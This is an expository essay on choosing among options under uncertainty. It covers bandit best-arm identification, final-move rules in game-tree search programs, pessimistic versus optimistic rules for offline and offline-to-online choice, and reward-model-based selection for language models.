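Methods for best-option identification aim directly at a good final choice. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe one such method, Successive Rejects, which divides the search among $K$ options into $K-1$ phases. In each phase the searcher tries all the remaining options equally often, then drops the one with the lowest average. With ten options and 1,000 trials, the standard schedule gives the first option dropped 41 trials and the last two 204 each, compared with 100 each if the trials were split evenly.

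The searcher thus spends most on the options that are hardest to tell apart. Under a rule with low cumulative regret, the runner-up would eventually get only a logarithmic share of the trials, but here it gets as many as the winner. The simple regret of Successive Rejects is of order

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{c\,n}{H\ln K}\right), \qquad H=\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $i^*$ is the best option and $\Delta_i$ is option $i$'s gap from it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this optimal up to a logarithmic factor. A rival with a gap of 0.1 adds 100 to $H$ and one with a gap of 0.4 adds 6.25, so one close rival makes the problem as hard as 16 distant ones.

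Research on best-option identification often measures failure by the probability of picking a wrong option. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) notes that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, this probability is an upper limit on simple regret. The limit can be very loose, because choosing an option worth 0.599 over one worth 0.600 counts as a complete failure but loses only 0.001.

After a UCB search, the searcher might pick either the option with the highest average or the one with the most trials. Bubeck and colleagues proved a much stronger guarantee for the option with the most trials. Its worst-case simple regret is at most of order $\sqrt{K\ln n/n}$, while their best bound for the highest average was of order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 0.005 and 0.27 for two options and a million rounds. An option gets the most trials only if its average stays high as its bonus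 shrinks, so a lucky start is not enough. In their simulations, however, picking the highest average worked better, and Bubeck and colleagues suspected that their bound for it was too pessimistic.

The averages may also mislead because of when the search ends. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* explains that stopping as soon as an average crosses a high threshold makes that average too high in expectation, because a lucky run ends the test while an unlucky one continues. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a tester stops if the first try succeeds but otherwise tries once more. The recorded average then has an expected value of 0.625. A searcher who uses posterior means with the right prior needs no correction for this, because a posterior mean depends only on what the searcher saw, not on why they stopped.

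### How game-playing programs pick a move

Many game-playing programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which combines an optimistic search with a separate final choice. The program builds a tree of positions that could arise from the current one. In each iteration, it follows a path of moves down the tree and adds a new position at the end. It evaluates that position by simulated play or with a neural network, then updates the average value of every move on the path. Choosing which move to follow at each position is a bandit problem, which programs usually solve with an upper confidence bound.

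Srivastava and Surana (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering*, list four rules for picking the move to play when the search is over:

- The "max child" is the move with the highest average value.
- The "robust child" is the move with the most visits.
- The "robust-max child" has both the highest average and the most visits, and the program keeps searching until such a move exists.
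- The "secure child" is the move with the highest lower confidence bound.

None of them includes an exploration bonus, although the search that produced the data used one throughout.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* gives its search score as

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N},$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $N$ its number of visits and $N_{\text{total}}$ the number of visits to the position it is played from. $P$, the policy, is the probability that the neural network gives the move before any search, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. After the search, Lc0 plays the most visited move.

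The rules can disagree, as in this invented example. A program has divided 1,000 visits among three moves, with $c = 1.5$ and values between 0 (a loss) and 1 (a win). We can be 95% confident that a move's true average exceeds its lower bound if each visit is like the result of an independent game. The last column gives each average after shrinking it towards 0.50, assuming that the true values of moves have a standard deviation of 0.05.

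| Move | Policy | Visits | Average value | Search score | Lower bound | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 600 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Y | 25% | 380 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Z | 1% | 20 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Z has the highest average, X the most visits and Y the highest lower bound. The search scores are almost equal, because each visit to a move lowers its score until another move's score is higher. If the scores level off near $\lambda$, a move's number of visits is roughly $cP\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}/(\lambda - Q)$. Visits therefore depend on the network's prior $P$ as well as on the results of the search, and X has the most visits mainly because the network gave it a high prior.

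Y also has the highest posterior mean. The lower bound and shrinkage lead to the same choice in this example because both discount Z's average, which comes from only 20 visits. A tree search normally records raw averages, so using a lower bound for the final choice can substitute for shrinkage, even if the programmer doesn't want to penalise uncertainty itself.

Visit counts are slow to change when a move turns out to be bad. Suppose a move has 600 of the first 900 visits when the program discovers that it loses, and its main rival has the other 300. Even if the rival gets all of the last 100 visits, it finishes with only 400, and the program plays the losing move. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) addresses this delay by comparing the average values of the two most visited moves and, if the second has the higher average, raising that move's chance of being the final choice.

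A lower confidence bound responds more directly to the averages. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, began using lower bounds to choose its final move in version 0.17, released in April 2019. The release notes list the change as an improvement but give no match results. *New Neural Net Architecture!*, which collects release notes for the later Go program KataGo, reports a "mild strength improvement" in short searches from a smoother lower-bound rule that also works with fewer visits.

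KataGo also improved when its search became more optimistic. Its early versions explored too little in long searches, so the developer made the exploration bonus increase with the logarithm of the number of visits. According to the notes in *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, this might add close to 100 Elo points at about 20,000 visits, or a score of about 64% against the old version. Later, a few thousand test games suggested that the increase was a little too steep, and the developer cut it by a third. These estimates are informal, but they show that a bolder search and a more careful final choice both improved the same program.

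How the lower bound is calculated matters. *Diversifying AI* (2023) combines several AlphaZero-style chess players into a team and tests a rule for choosing between them that reverses the sign of the search bonus. Applied to the three moves above, that rule would pick Z. The bonus is proportional to the probability the network's policy gives a move, which was low for Z, so the rule would subtract only about 0.02 from Z's average after 20 visits, but about 0.03 from Y's after 380. A bound based on the statistical error of the average avoids this problem.

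The effect of the final rule also varies between games. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS*, Kowalski, Ciężkowski and colleagues (2026) studied games with hidden cards. Their program builds several search trees, each with a different guess about the cards. With five trees, it scored 53.8% against a standard opponent in the card game Jaipur when it chose the move with the highest total score, 51.6% when it chose the move with the most total visits, and 47.6% when each tree had one vote. The margin of error was about 2.2 points. In another card game, Lost Cities, the three rules scored within half a point of each other.

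Kowalski and colleagues also use both kinds of bound to decide when to stop searching a tree. If the leading move's lower bound is above every alternative's upper bound, further simulations should not change the recommended move, so the program can run them on other trees instead. In the example above, X's upper bound is 0.58 and Y's lower bound is 0.53, so the search would continue.

### Errors that a lower bound misses

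A lower confidence bound protects against random error, but a neural network's evaluation of a position can also be wrong in the same direction every time. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the program on Go endgame puzzles whose right answers an exact solver can compute. With its strong network, KataGo solved 74% of the 22 original puzzles using 100 visits per move, and 58% using the network's policy alone.

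More search did not always help. As Husna and Müller increased the number of visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then began to fall. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move in a deeper search. The lower bounds of the losing moves stayed high throughout. In another puzzle with only one winning move, almost all visits went to a losing move after 25,600 visits.

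More visits narrow the interval around an average, but if the network makes related mistakes throughout a part of the tree, the interval narrows around the wrong value. Correcting for this would require outside evidence about how large the network's errors tend to be in such positions.

### Why unvisited moves start low

UCB1 begins by trying every option once. A Go program that did the same might need 361 visits for the first move alone, and nearly as many at every later position it reached. Programs in the Leela family instead give an unvisited move an initial value below the average for the position it is played from. In Lc0, the size of this reduction depends on the share of the policy that belongs to moves the search has already visited.

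AlphaZero gives every unvisited move the value of a draw. Untried moves therefore look better than examined ones in a losing position and worse in a winning one. Starting each unvisited move at the value of its parent position avoids both problems.

The further reduction makes sense because the network supplies a strong prior, learned from a very large number of games, about which moves tend to be good. The search generally visits the moves with the highest policy first, so a move that is still unvisited is probably one the network rated low, and the remaining moves get worse on average as the search continues. Being untried is therefore evidence against a move, whereas in the earlier bandit problems it meant only that the option was unknown.

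The program still explores, because it adds the usual bonus to this low starting value. With the settings in the example above, an unvisited move with a policy of 1% gets a bonus of 0.47, which falls to 0.24 after one visit. As with A and B, the correction based on the prior comes first, followed by the bonus for what a trial might reveal.

If the network's policy is badly wrong, however, a strong move may get no visits in a short search. KataGo therefore adjusts its starting values to the results so far. It tries new moves more readily when the visited moves turn out worse than expected, and gives the visited moves more visits when they turn out better. The developer estimated that this and some other settings changes together added 15 to 40 Elo points.

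### One set of beliefs, two decisions

Ranking B first during the search and A first at the end is consistent, because the same beliefs can support trying B and rule out committing to it.

Suppose the chooser has one trial round and must then stay with a single option for ten rounds. The payoffs of A and B both have a standard deviation of 0.5. With the posteriors above, the expected totals over the eleven rounds are as follows.

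| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Try B once, then commit to the option with the higher posterior mean | 9.93 |
| Try A once, then commit to the option with the higher posterior mean | 8.99 |
| Commit to A from the start | 8.80 |
| Commit to B from the start | 5.08 |

Trying B is the best plan and committing to B is the worst, although every figure assumes the same 36% chance that B is the better option. A chooser who tries B can still return to A, but one who commits to B accepts its lower mean in all eleven rounds. It would be inconsistent to use a different probability for each decision without new evidence in between.

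Leela Chess Zero uses different final rules in training and in matches for a similar reason. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that when Leela plays itself in training, it adds random noise to the policy at the current position and picks its move at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts. It may lose a game by playing a weaker move, but the variety gives the network more to learn from. In a match, it adds no noise and plays the most visited move.

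## Is pessimism the right rule when there is only one choice?

With one choice left, the exploration bonus is zero, which removes a reason to favour unfamiliar options but doesn't give a reason to penalise them. The LCB rule penalises them because it picks the option with the highest worst plausible value. It is still a common recommendation for choosing an option using a fixed set of data.

If no outcome is ruinous, someone with a sound prior who wants the highest expected payoff should pick the option with the highest posterior mean. No other rule does better on average, and shrinkage toward the prior mean has already lowered the estimate of an unfamiliar option that looks good. The case for penalizing unfamiliar options is stronger when the chooser has only estimates that haven't been shrunk this way.

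### A penalty in place of a prior

Options A and B from the opening section had raw estimates of 1.0 and 1.5, with noise standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. B has the higher raw estimate, but subtracting one standard deviation of noise from each gives 0.5 for A and 0 for B, which puts A ahead, as the posterior means do. Shrinkage lowers A's estimate by 0.20, or 0.4 standard deviations of its noise, and B's by 1.04, or 0.7 standard deviations. For these two options, a lower bound on the raw estimates is therefore a rough substitute for shrinkage.

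The LCB rule also works in titotal's simulation of thirty charitable programmes, whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The highest estimate among the fifteen well-measured programmes is on average about 194 lives above the mean, and the highest among the fifteen poorly measured ones is about 388 above it. The rule subtracts two standard deviations of noise, which is 100 lives for the well-measured programmes and 400 for the poorly measured ones, leaving 94 and −12. It therefore usually picks a well-measured programme, which is the right choice.

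The same penalty does harm when there are only two options. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options whose true values come from a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and whose estimates are as noisy as A's and B's.

| Rule | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| Highest posterior mean | 0.42 |
| Highest raw estimate | 0.38 |
| Highest raw estimate minus one standard deviation of noise | 0.34 |
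| Highest raw estimate plus one standard deviation of noise | 0.34 |

With only two options, a penalty and a bonus of the same size are equally bad. Among thirty options, the highest estimate is almost always above average, so it is probably too high. But with two, the noisier estimate is below average half the time, and is then probably too low. Subtracting a penalty makes that error worse, whereas shrinkage would raise the estimate toward the average.

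Combining shrinkage with a penalty can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose option C has a raw estimate of 3.0 and noise of 1.5, so its posterior mean is 0.92, compared with 0.80 for A. Subtracting the noise from each raw estimate also puts C ahead, with a lower bound of 1.5 against 0.5. But subtracting a posterior standard deviation from each posterior mean gives 0.09 for C and 0.35 for A. Someone who uses both corrections therefore picks A and gives up 0.12 on average.

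### Why overestimates do more damage

The usual argument for the LCB rule comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions, without further trials. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that applies to any choice based on scores. If $f(x)$ is an option's true value, $\hat f(x)$ its score, $x^*$ the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest score, then

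$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \min_x\Big(\big[f(x^*) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x)-\hat f(x)\big]\Big) + \max_x\big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big).$$

The first term on the right is small if at least one good option's score isn't much too low. The second is small only if no option's score is much too high. One large overestimate can therefore lead to a bad choice, while underestimates matter little as long as at least one good option isn't badly underestimated.

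Suppose the best option's estimate is accurate to within 0.1 and the least familiar option's to within 1.0. The greedy rule could lose up to 1.1. Under the LCB rule, no option's score exceeds its true value, and the best option's score is at most 0.2 below its true value, so the loss is at most 0.2.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and the greedy rule may do much better in practice. Buckman and colleagues argue that it often won't, because in most real tasks bad policies (ways of acting) far outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them. But this argument amounts to a prior belief that an unfamiliar policy is probably bad. Someone with that belief could shrink uncertain estimates towards a low average instead of subtracting a penalty.

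The bound is lowest when the penalty covers the full width of the uncertainty, but Buckman and colleagues say the best penalty is generally between zero and that amount.

### One choice from fixed data

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined whether pessimism is better in the simplest setting. A chooser receives $n_i$ past payoffs from each of $k$ options, can't collect more, and must pick one option. The options' true averages lie between 0 and 1, and individual payoffs vary around those averages with a standard deviation of about 1. The loss is the simple regret.

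The rules they compare all choose the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is option $i$'s average in the data. A positive $\alpha$ gives the UCB rule, a negative $\alpha$ gives the LCB rule, and zero gives the greedy rule. The adjustment is largest for the options with the least data.

Xiao and colleagues proved that all these rules are nearly optimal in the worst case, as long as $\alpha$ is no larger than the confidence intervals require. To see why, let $\beta/\sqrt{n_i}$ be the half-width of option $i$'s interval, and suppose every true average lies inside its interval. If $\alpha$ is between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, each score is within $2\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ of the true average, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of observations for any option, so the chosen option is at most $4\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ worse than the best.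 The argument still works if the chooser adds a bonus to some options and a penalty to others.

No rule can guarantee a loss much smaller than this. Suppose a familiar option is worth exactly 0.5, and an unfamiliar one with 25 observations is worth either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. The average of 25 payoffs has a standard error of 0.2, so it points to the wrong option 16% of the time, and each mistake loses 0.2. A penalty for the unfamiliar option's short record would prevent some mistakes when that option is worth 0.3 but cause more when it is worth 0.7. The best rule here is therefore to take the unfamiliar option whenever its average is above 0.5.

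A different prior leads to a different rule. In another construction from the proofs of Xiao and colleagues, exactly one option is good, and it is equally likely to be any of them. If the good option is worth 1 and the others 0, the best choice is the option with the highest value of $n_i(\hat\mu_i - \tfrac12)$. More observations make an average stronger evidence, so they raise the score of an option that averages above ½ and lower the score of one that averages below it. An option that averages 0.6 over 25 observations scores 2.5, while one that averages 0.9 over four scores 1.6, so the more familiar option is the better choice. But if the averages are 0.3 over 25 observations and 0.1 over four, the scores are −5 and −1.6, and the less familiar option is the better choice despite its lower average.

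The worst-case result is also weak for small samples. With 100 options, Xiao and colleagues' upper bound is below 1, the largest possible loss, only if every option has at least about 770 observations. Still, the result shows that this kind of worst-case guarantee isn't enough to choose between optimism and pessimism.

### No rule is best everywhere

For repeated choices, Lai and Robbins found a standard that one rule can meet on every problem. Xiao and colleagues proved that no such rule exists for a single choice from fixed data. For any rule, there is a problem on which some other rule, also nearly optimal in the worst case, does better by an arbitrarily large factor.

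The proof uses pairs of problems that mirror each other. For example, two options have 100 observations each and true averages that differ by 0.3, with option 1 better in one problem and option 2 better in the other. A chooser who doesn't know which is better and picks the higher observed average is wrong 1.7% of the time in both problems. Another chooser, who takes option 2 only if it leads by at least 0.2, is wrong only 0.02% of the time when option 1 is better, or about 80 times less often, but 24% of the time when option 2 is better. Each choice of threshold favours one of the two problems, and the ratio between the two choosers' error rates grows without limit as the amount of data increases.

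Since no rule always wins, the useful comparison is between the kinds of data that suit each one. The bounds that Xiao and colleagues derive imply these conditions:

- LCB does well if at least one good option has plenty of data.
- UCB does well if there is a good option and everything worse than it has plenty of data.
- The greedy rule does well if there is a good option with plenty of data and everything worse than it has plenty too.

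Consider a visitor who can eat out only once and chooses a restaurant from a friend's notes. If the friend went to one excellent restaurant a hundred times and to every other place once, LCB picks the excellent one, while UCB picks a place the friend tried only once. If the friend went to all the bad restaurants often and barely tried the good ones, LCB picks a bad restaurant and UCB picks a good one.

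The condition for UCB is much harder to meet when there are many options. Xiao and colleagues considered the case where a random subset of the options has unlimited data and each of the others has one observation. With two options, LCB has the better bound at least half the time. With ten options, of which five have unlimited data, LCB has the better bound for at least 251 of the 252 possible subsets. The exception is when the five options with unlimited data are the five worst.

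These are comparisons between upper bounds, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. One set had 100 options, with true averages spaced 0.01 apart. When 30% of the data came from one option and the rest was spread evenly, LCB did best, whether that option was the best or the tenth best. UCB did best when the best option supplied only one in 10,000 observations, and also when the ten best options had hardly any data.

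In another set, they varied the number of options. With two, LCB and UCB each did better on half of the problems. As the number grew, the share of problems on which LCB was best quickly approached 100%. The earlier calculations with two options and thirty programmes show the same pattern.

LCB may work even better on real records than on records of random choices, because people tend to repeat choices that worked. A long record is then evidence that an option is good, beyond what its average shows. A prior could account for this directly, but LCB benefits from it without one.

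### A criterion that favours caution

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a standard by which LCB is the right rule. They started from an inequality that other researchers had used before. Suppose each true average $\mu_i$ lies within $b_i$ of its estimate, and write $L_i$ for the lower bound, which is the estimate minus $b_i$. Let $i'$ be the option with the highest lower bound, and $a^*$ the best option, with average $\mu^*$. Then

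$$\mu_{i'} \;\ge\; L_{i'} \;\ge\; L_{a^*} \;\ge\; \mu^* - 2b_{a^*}.$$

The first step holds because $i'$ is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because that bound is the highest. The third holds because the best option's estimate is at most $b_{a^*}$ too low. The chooser therefore loses at most $2b_{a^*}$, which depends only on how well they know the best option. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, call this the key advantage of pessimistic guarantees. For example, a website that wants a better policy for choosing what to show its visitors needs good data on only one good policy.

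The weighted criterion divides the regret on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if you already knew which option was best. By this standard, LCB is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ of optimal, where $n$ is the total number of observations. For UCB and the greedy rule, the factor can be arbitrarily many times larger.

The criterion allows large losses when the best option has little data, which is when LCB fails. It therefore describes when pessimism is useful, which is all Xiao and colleagues claim for it, but it doesn't show that a chooser should accept those losses.

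In defence of pessimism, they also cite a 1989 result by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. It shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors, which is the gamma-maximin rule from the earlier discussion of free evidence. A person who accepts those axioms has a reason to penalise uncertainty even in a final choice, but one who only wants the highest expected payoff does not.

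### From one choice to many

Many decisions fall between a single choice and an endless series of choices. A company may have years of records and expect to use what it learns for a few months. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies how the better rule changes as the number of later choices grows.

In their model, a learner starts with $m$ past observations of $K$ options, $m_i$ of them from option $i$, and then makes $T$ choices. They measure the learner's total loss relative to someone who always takes the best option, and also relative to someone who keeps choosing options in the same proportions as in the old data. A company that replaces a working system usually cares about the second comparison too, because the new system shouldn't do worse than the old one.

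The table gives the order of the largest possible expected loss, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $m_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $m_i$.

| Later choices | LCB against the best option | UCB against the best option | LCB against past practice | UCB against past practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ | $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ | at most $\sum_i\sqrt{m_i}/m$ | $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ |
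| $m$ | $m/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ | $\sqrt{Km}$ | at most $\sum_i\sqrt{m_i}$ | at most $\sqrt{Km}$ |
| $T$, much larger than $m$ | $T/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ | at most $T\sum_i\sqrt{m_i}/m$ | at most $\sqrt{KT}$ |

Xiao and colleagues found that, for a single choice, UCB and LCB do equally well when compared with the best option. LCB is safer when compared with past practice, unless the old data cover all options evenly. Over $T$ choices, LCB's loss grows in proportion to $T$, while UCB's grows only with the square root of $T$.

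Suppose 10,000 past choices were split evenly between two of ten options. For one new choice, UCB picks an untried option, which could be far worse than the familiar two. LCB picks one of the familiar two and loses at most about 0.014 against past practice. That loss can recur in every round, so over $T$ rounds LCB's total loss is about $0.014\,T$, compared with $\sqrt{10\,T}$ for UCB. The two totals are equal at about 50,000 rounds, five times the number of past choices. Constants and logarithms would move this point, but the calculation shows how long optimism can take to catch up when it is measured against an established practice. If the past choices had covered all ten options evenly, UCB would not have had this disadvantage, even at the start.

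Like the greedy rule, LCB can miss a better option forever, because it collects data only on the option it already prefers. Sentenac and colleagues prove this with an example in which the best option has the least data and each other option pays the same amount every time. If bad luck in the old data puts the best option's lower bound below another's, LCB takes that other option and, since its payoff never drops, keeps taking it. If the best option has 25 past observations, LCB can lose an average of at least 0.03 per round, however long it runs.

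### Spending an exploration budget

Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm called OTO, for offline-to-online, that switches between the two rules. In each round it computes an exploration budget. If the budget is positive, it takes the option UCB recommends. Otherwise, it takes the one LCB recommends.

The budget limits how far total payoffs could fall below a safe benchmark. Let $L$ be the highest lower bound in the old data and $c$ a small allowance per round, so that the benchmark is $L - c$. In each round the budget is the sum of three parts:

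- For each earlier round spent exploring, it adds the current lower bound of the option tried, minus the benchmark.
- For the option that UCB recommends now, it adds the same difference.
- It adds $c$ for every safe round so far and for every round still to come.

The last part lets the algorithm count safe choices that it could make later toward its current budget. Suppose $L$ is 0.50 and $c$ is 0.02, so the benchmark is 0.48, and the options being explored have a lower bound of 0 throughout. With 200 rounds to play, the budget in round $t$ is $4 - 0.5t$. It runs out after seven trials, and from then on the algorithm follows LCB. With 2,000 rounds, the algorithm could make 79 such trials. If the lower bound of an explored option rises above 0.50, each round spent on that option adds more to the budget than the 0.02 it uses up, and exploration can continue.

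The allowance $c$ is $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ is a tuning parameter and $\beta$ measures the uncertainty about past practice. With high probability, OTO loses at most $(1+\alpha)\beta$ per round against past practice. Its loss against the best option has a bound like UCB's plus a term proportional to $1/\alpha$. OTO is identical to LCB when $\alpha$ is zero and behaves like UCB when $\alpha$ is large.

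Sentenac and colleagues tested OTO on two problems, each with 20 options and 2,000 past observations, 200 for each of the first ten options and none for the others. The familiar options succeeded 50% of the time. In one problem, every unseen option succeeded 25% of the time. In the other, one unseen option succeeded 75% of the time. The learner knew the number of rounds. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and ran each test 200 times.

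| Unseen options | Rounds | LCB's expected loss | Better of LCB and UCB | What OTO did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All worse | 200 | 0 | LCB | Explored, then switched to LCB |
| All worse | 2,000 | 0 | LCB | Explored, then switched to LCB |
| One better | 200 | 50 | LCB | Explored, then switched to LCB |
| One better | 2,000 | 500 | UCB | Followed UCB throughout |

In the third test, LCB never found the best option and so lost 0.25 successes per round, but UCB did no better in 200 rounds. Missing the best option put LCB behind UCB only when there were enough rounds to find that option and then use it.

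If the number of rounds is unknown, OTO starts with an estimate of two and doubles it whenever it is reached. As a result, it explores in short bursts. This hurts performance more in problems where UCB is the better rule, because OTO returns to LCB between the early bursts.

A second experiment used records of mobile advertisements from a 2014 data competition. The options were models that predict which advertisement a user will click. Sentenac and colleagues trained model 1 on a random sample of records and let it choose advertisements 30,000 times. They then trained models 2 to 7 on the results, which were biased because they included only advertisements model 1 had chosen.

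On held-out data from those results, model 3 looked best, with a prediction error of 0.566 against 0.666 for model 1. On a random sample of advertisements, model 3's error was 0.640 and model 1's was 0.394. In every test, choosing the model that looked best on the biased data led to fewer clicks than the bandit methods did. Adding a statistical margin for random noise would not have fixed this, because the biased data measured performance on the wrong mix of advertisements.

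Model 8, which Sentenac and colleagues trained on the original sample, was slightly better than model 1. When model 8 was among the candidates, LCB got more clicks than UCB over 3,000 rounds but fewer over 300,000. When every new model was worse than model 1, LCB did better over both lengths. OTO with $\alpha$ set to 0.3 or 1 came close to the better rule each time.

### The same change of sign in language models

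Developers of language models face this choice between optimism and pessimism when they train on human preferences. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function to those comparisons to predict how much people would like any answer. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers may have only a fixed set of comparisons, or they may collect new ones as the model changes.

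Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, handle both cases with one formula. Confidence bounds are hard to compute for a large neural network, so they change how the reward function is fitted instead. Their method picks the reward function $r$ that minimises

$$\ell(r) - s\,\alpha\,J^*(r).$$

Here $\ell(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve if $r$ were correct, after a deduction for departing from the original model. The constant $\alpha$ is positive. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if the developers can collect new comparisons and $-1$ if they can't.

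Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well. Both give the usual style of answer a reward of 1, but the first gives an unusual style 2 and the second gives it 0. Leaving aside the deduction, the best achievable value is 2 under the first function and 1 under the second. With $s=+1$ the method adopts the first, so the model tries the unusual style and new comparisons show whether people like it. With $s=-1$ it adopts the second, so the model keeps to the usual style and new comparisons don't test the unusual one.

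The method's guarantees match those of standard optimistic and pessimistic methods if rewards are a weighted sum of known features. The experiments support the pessimistic version more clearly. It beat two standard methods on multiple-choice science questions, using a fixed set of comparisons and three language models. One of those methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), got much worse after 1,000 training steps, while the pessimistic version stayed about as accurate.

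With new comparisons, the optimistic version beat an online form of DPO at summarising posts, and a stronger exploration term helped. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, the optimistic version's best score was 22.53%, against 22.19% for DPO, and after three rounds of training DPO was slightly ahead. Cen and colleagues took the DPO figures from another paper, so such a small gap is weak evidence about the value of optimism.

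### Choosing among sampled answers

A similar choice arises after training. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model writes $N$ answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. No further information about the answers arrives before the choice. The scores contain errors, so the optimizer's curse applies here too, with perhaps thousands of options.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed how the curse grows with $N$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the expected loss is at most about

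$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the language model's answers. $C$ is larger when the language model rarely writes good answers. (It includes a logarithmic factor.) The first term falls with $N$ because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a bad answer with a very high score. If $C$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the bound is about 0.2 at $N=100$ but 1 at $N=10{,}000$. Huang and colleagues proved that the growth with $N$ really occurs on some problems.

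Their alternative limits how strongly the scores can favour a rare answer. It doesn't always take the top answer. It sets a threshold $\lambda$ and draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\max\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta},\,0\right),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the language model writes answer $y$, and $\hat r(y)$ is the answer's score. The constant $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ is the value at which the probabilities add up to 1. With four equally likely answers that score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.55. The method then returns the top answer 87.5% of the time and the second 12.5%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 lowers these to 53% and 28%, and the third answer gets the remaining 19%.

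If the model also writes a bad answer once in 10,000 times, and that answer wrongly scores 1, best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. The cautious method with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies the answer's probability by only about 4.5, to less than one in 2,000, and sampling more answers doesn't change this. Huang and colleagues proved that their method's loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible if $\beta$ is set well, and that its guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows.

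In their experiments, the benefit depended on the quality of the reward model. The language model Phi-3-Mini generated up to 8,192 answers to each school mathematics question. Each figure is the change in accuracy compared with a single answer from Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Best-of-$N$ | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (smallest) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
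| ArmoRM (largest) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Caution clearly helped only with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues reported its best setting of $\beta$ but kept $N$ fixed for best-of-$N$. Across all their tasks, many of the differences were not statistically significant.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to best-of-$N$. It judges a method by its win rate, how often people would prefer its answers to a comparison answer, rather than by average reward. By that measure, best-of-$N$ is already optimal if $N$ is well chosen, though too large an $N$ still rewards answers that exploit errors in the scores. The paper proposes a cautious variant that avoids this problem, but the variant has its own parameter to tune and otherwise performs about the same. The paper therefore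 expects best-of-$N$ to remain the usual method wherever the problem is not a concern.

Both papers treat the reward model's scores as the only evidence about an answer. If a program can check answers directly, for example by verifying a proof, it can reject an overrated answer and try another. Huang and colleagues suggest that methods that explore might then be useful again.

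## When does the risk of irreversible loss outweigh the value of trying?

In all the choices so far, a bad trial led to a limited loss, and the chooser could then return to a familiar option. Other trials can make that return impossible, as when a failed venture bankrupts a firm or a failed operation kills the patient. A short calculation shows how much this changes the argument for exploring.

### The arithmetic of ruin

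Suppose a familiar option pays 1 per period for $T$ periods. An unfamiliar option has a 30% chance of being better, in which case it pays 1.1 in every period. With probability $p$, trying it ends all payoffs. Otherwise it fails harmlessly, and the chooser loses 0.5 once and goes back to the familiar option. Compared with never trying, the expected gain is

$$0.03T - 0.5(0.7-p) - pT.$$

Here $0.03T$ is the expected gain from a 30% chance of an extra 0.1 per period, $0.5(0.7-p)$ is the expected loss from a harmless failure, and $pT$ is the expected loss from ruin.

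| Periods | Gain if $p=0$ | Gain if $p=0.02$ | Gain if $p=0.04$ | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.24 | −0.43 | none |
| 100 | 2.65 | 0.66 | −1.33 | 0.0266 |
| 1,000 | 29.65 | 9.66 | −10.33 | 0.0297 |

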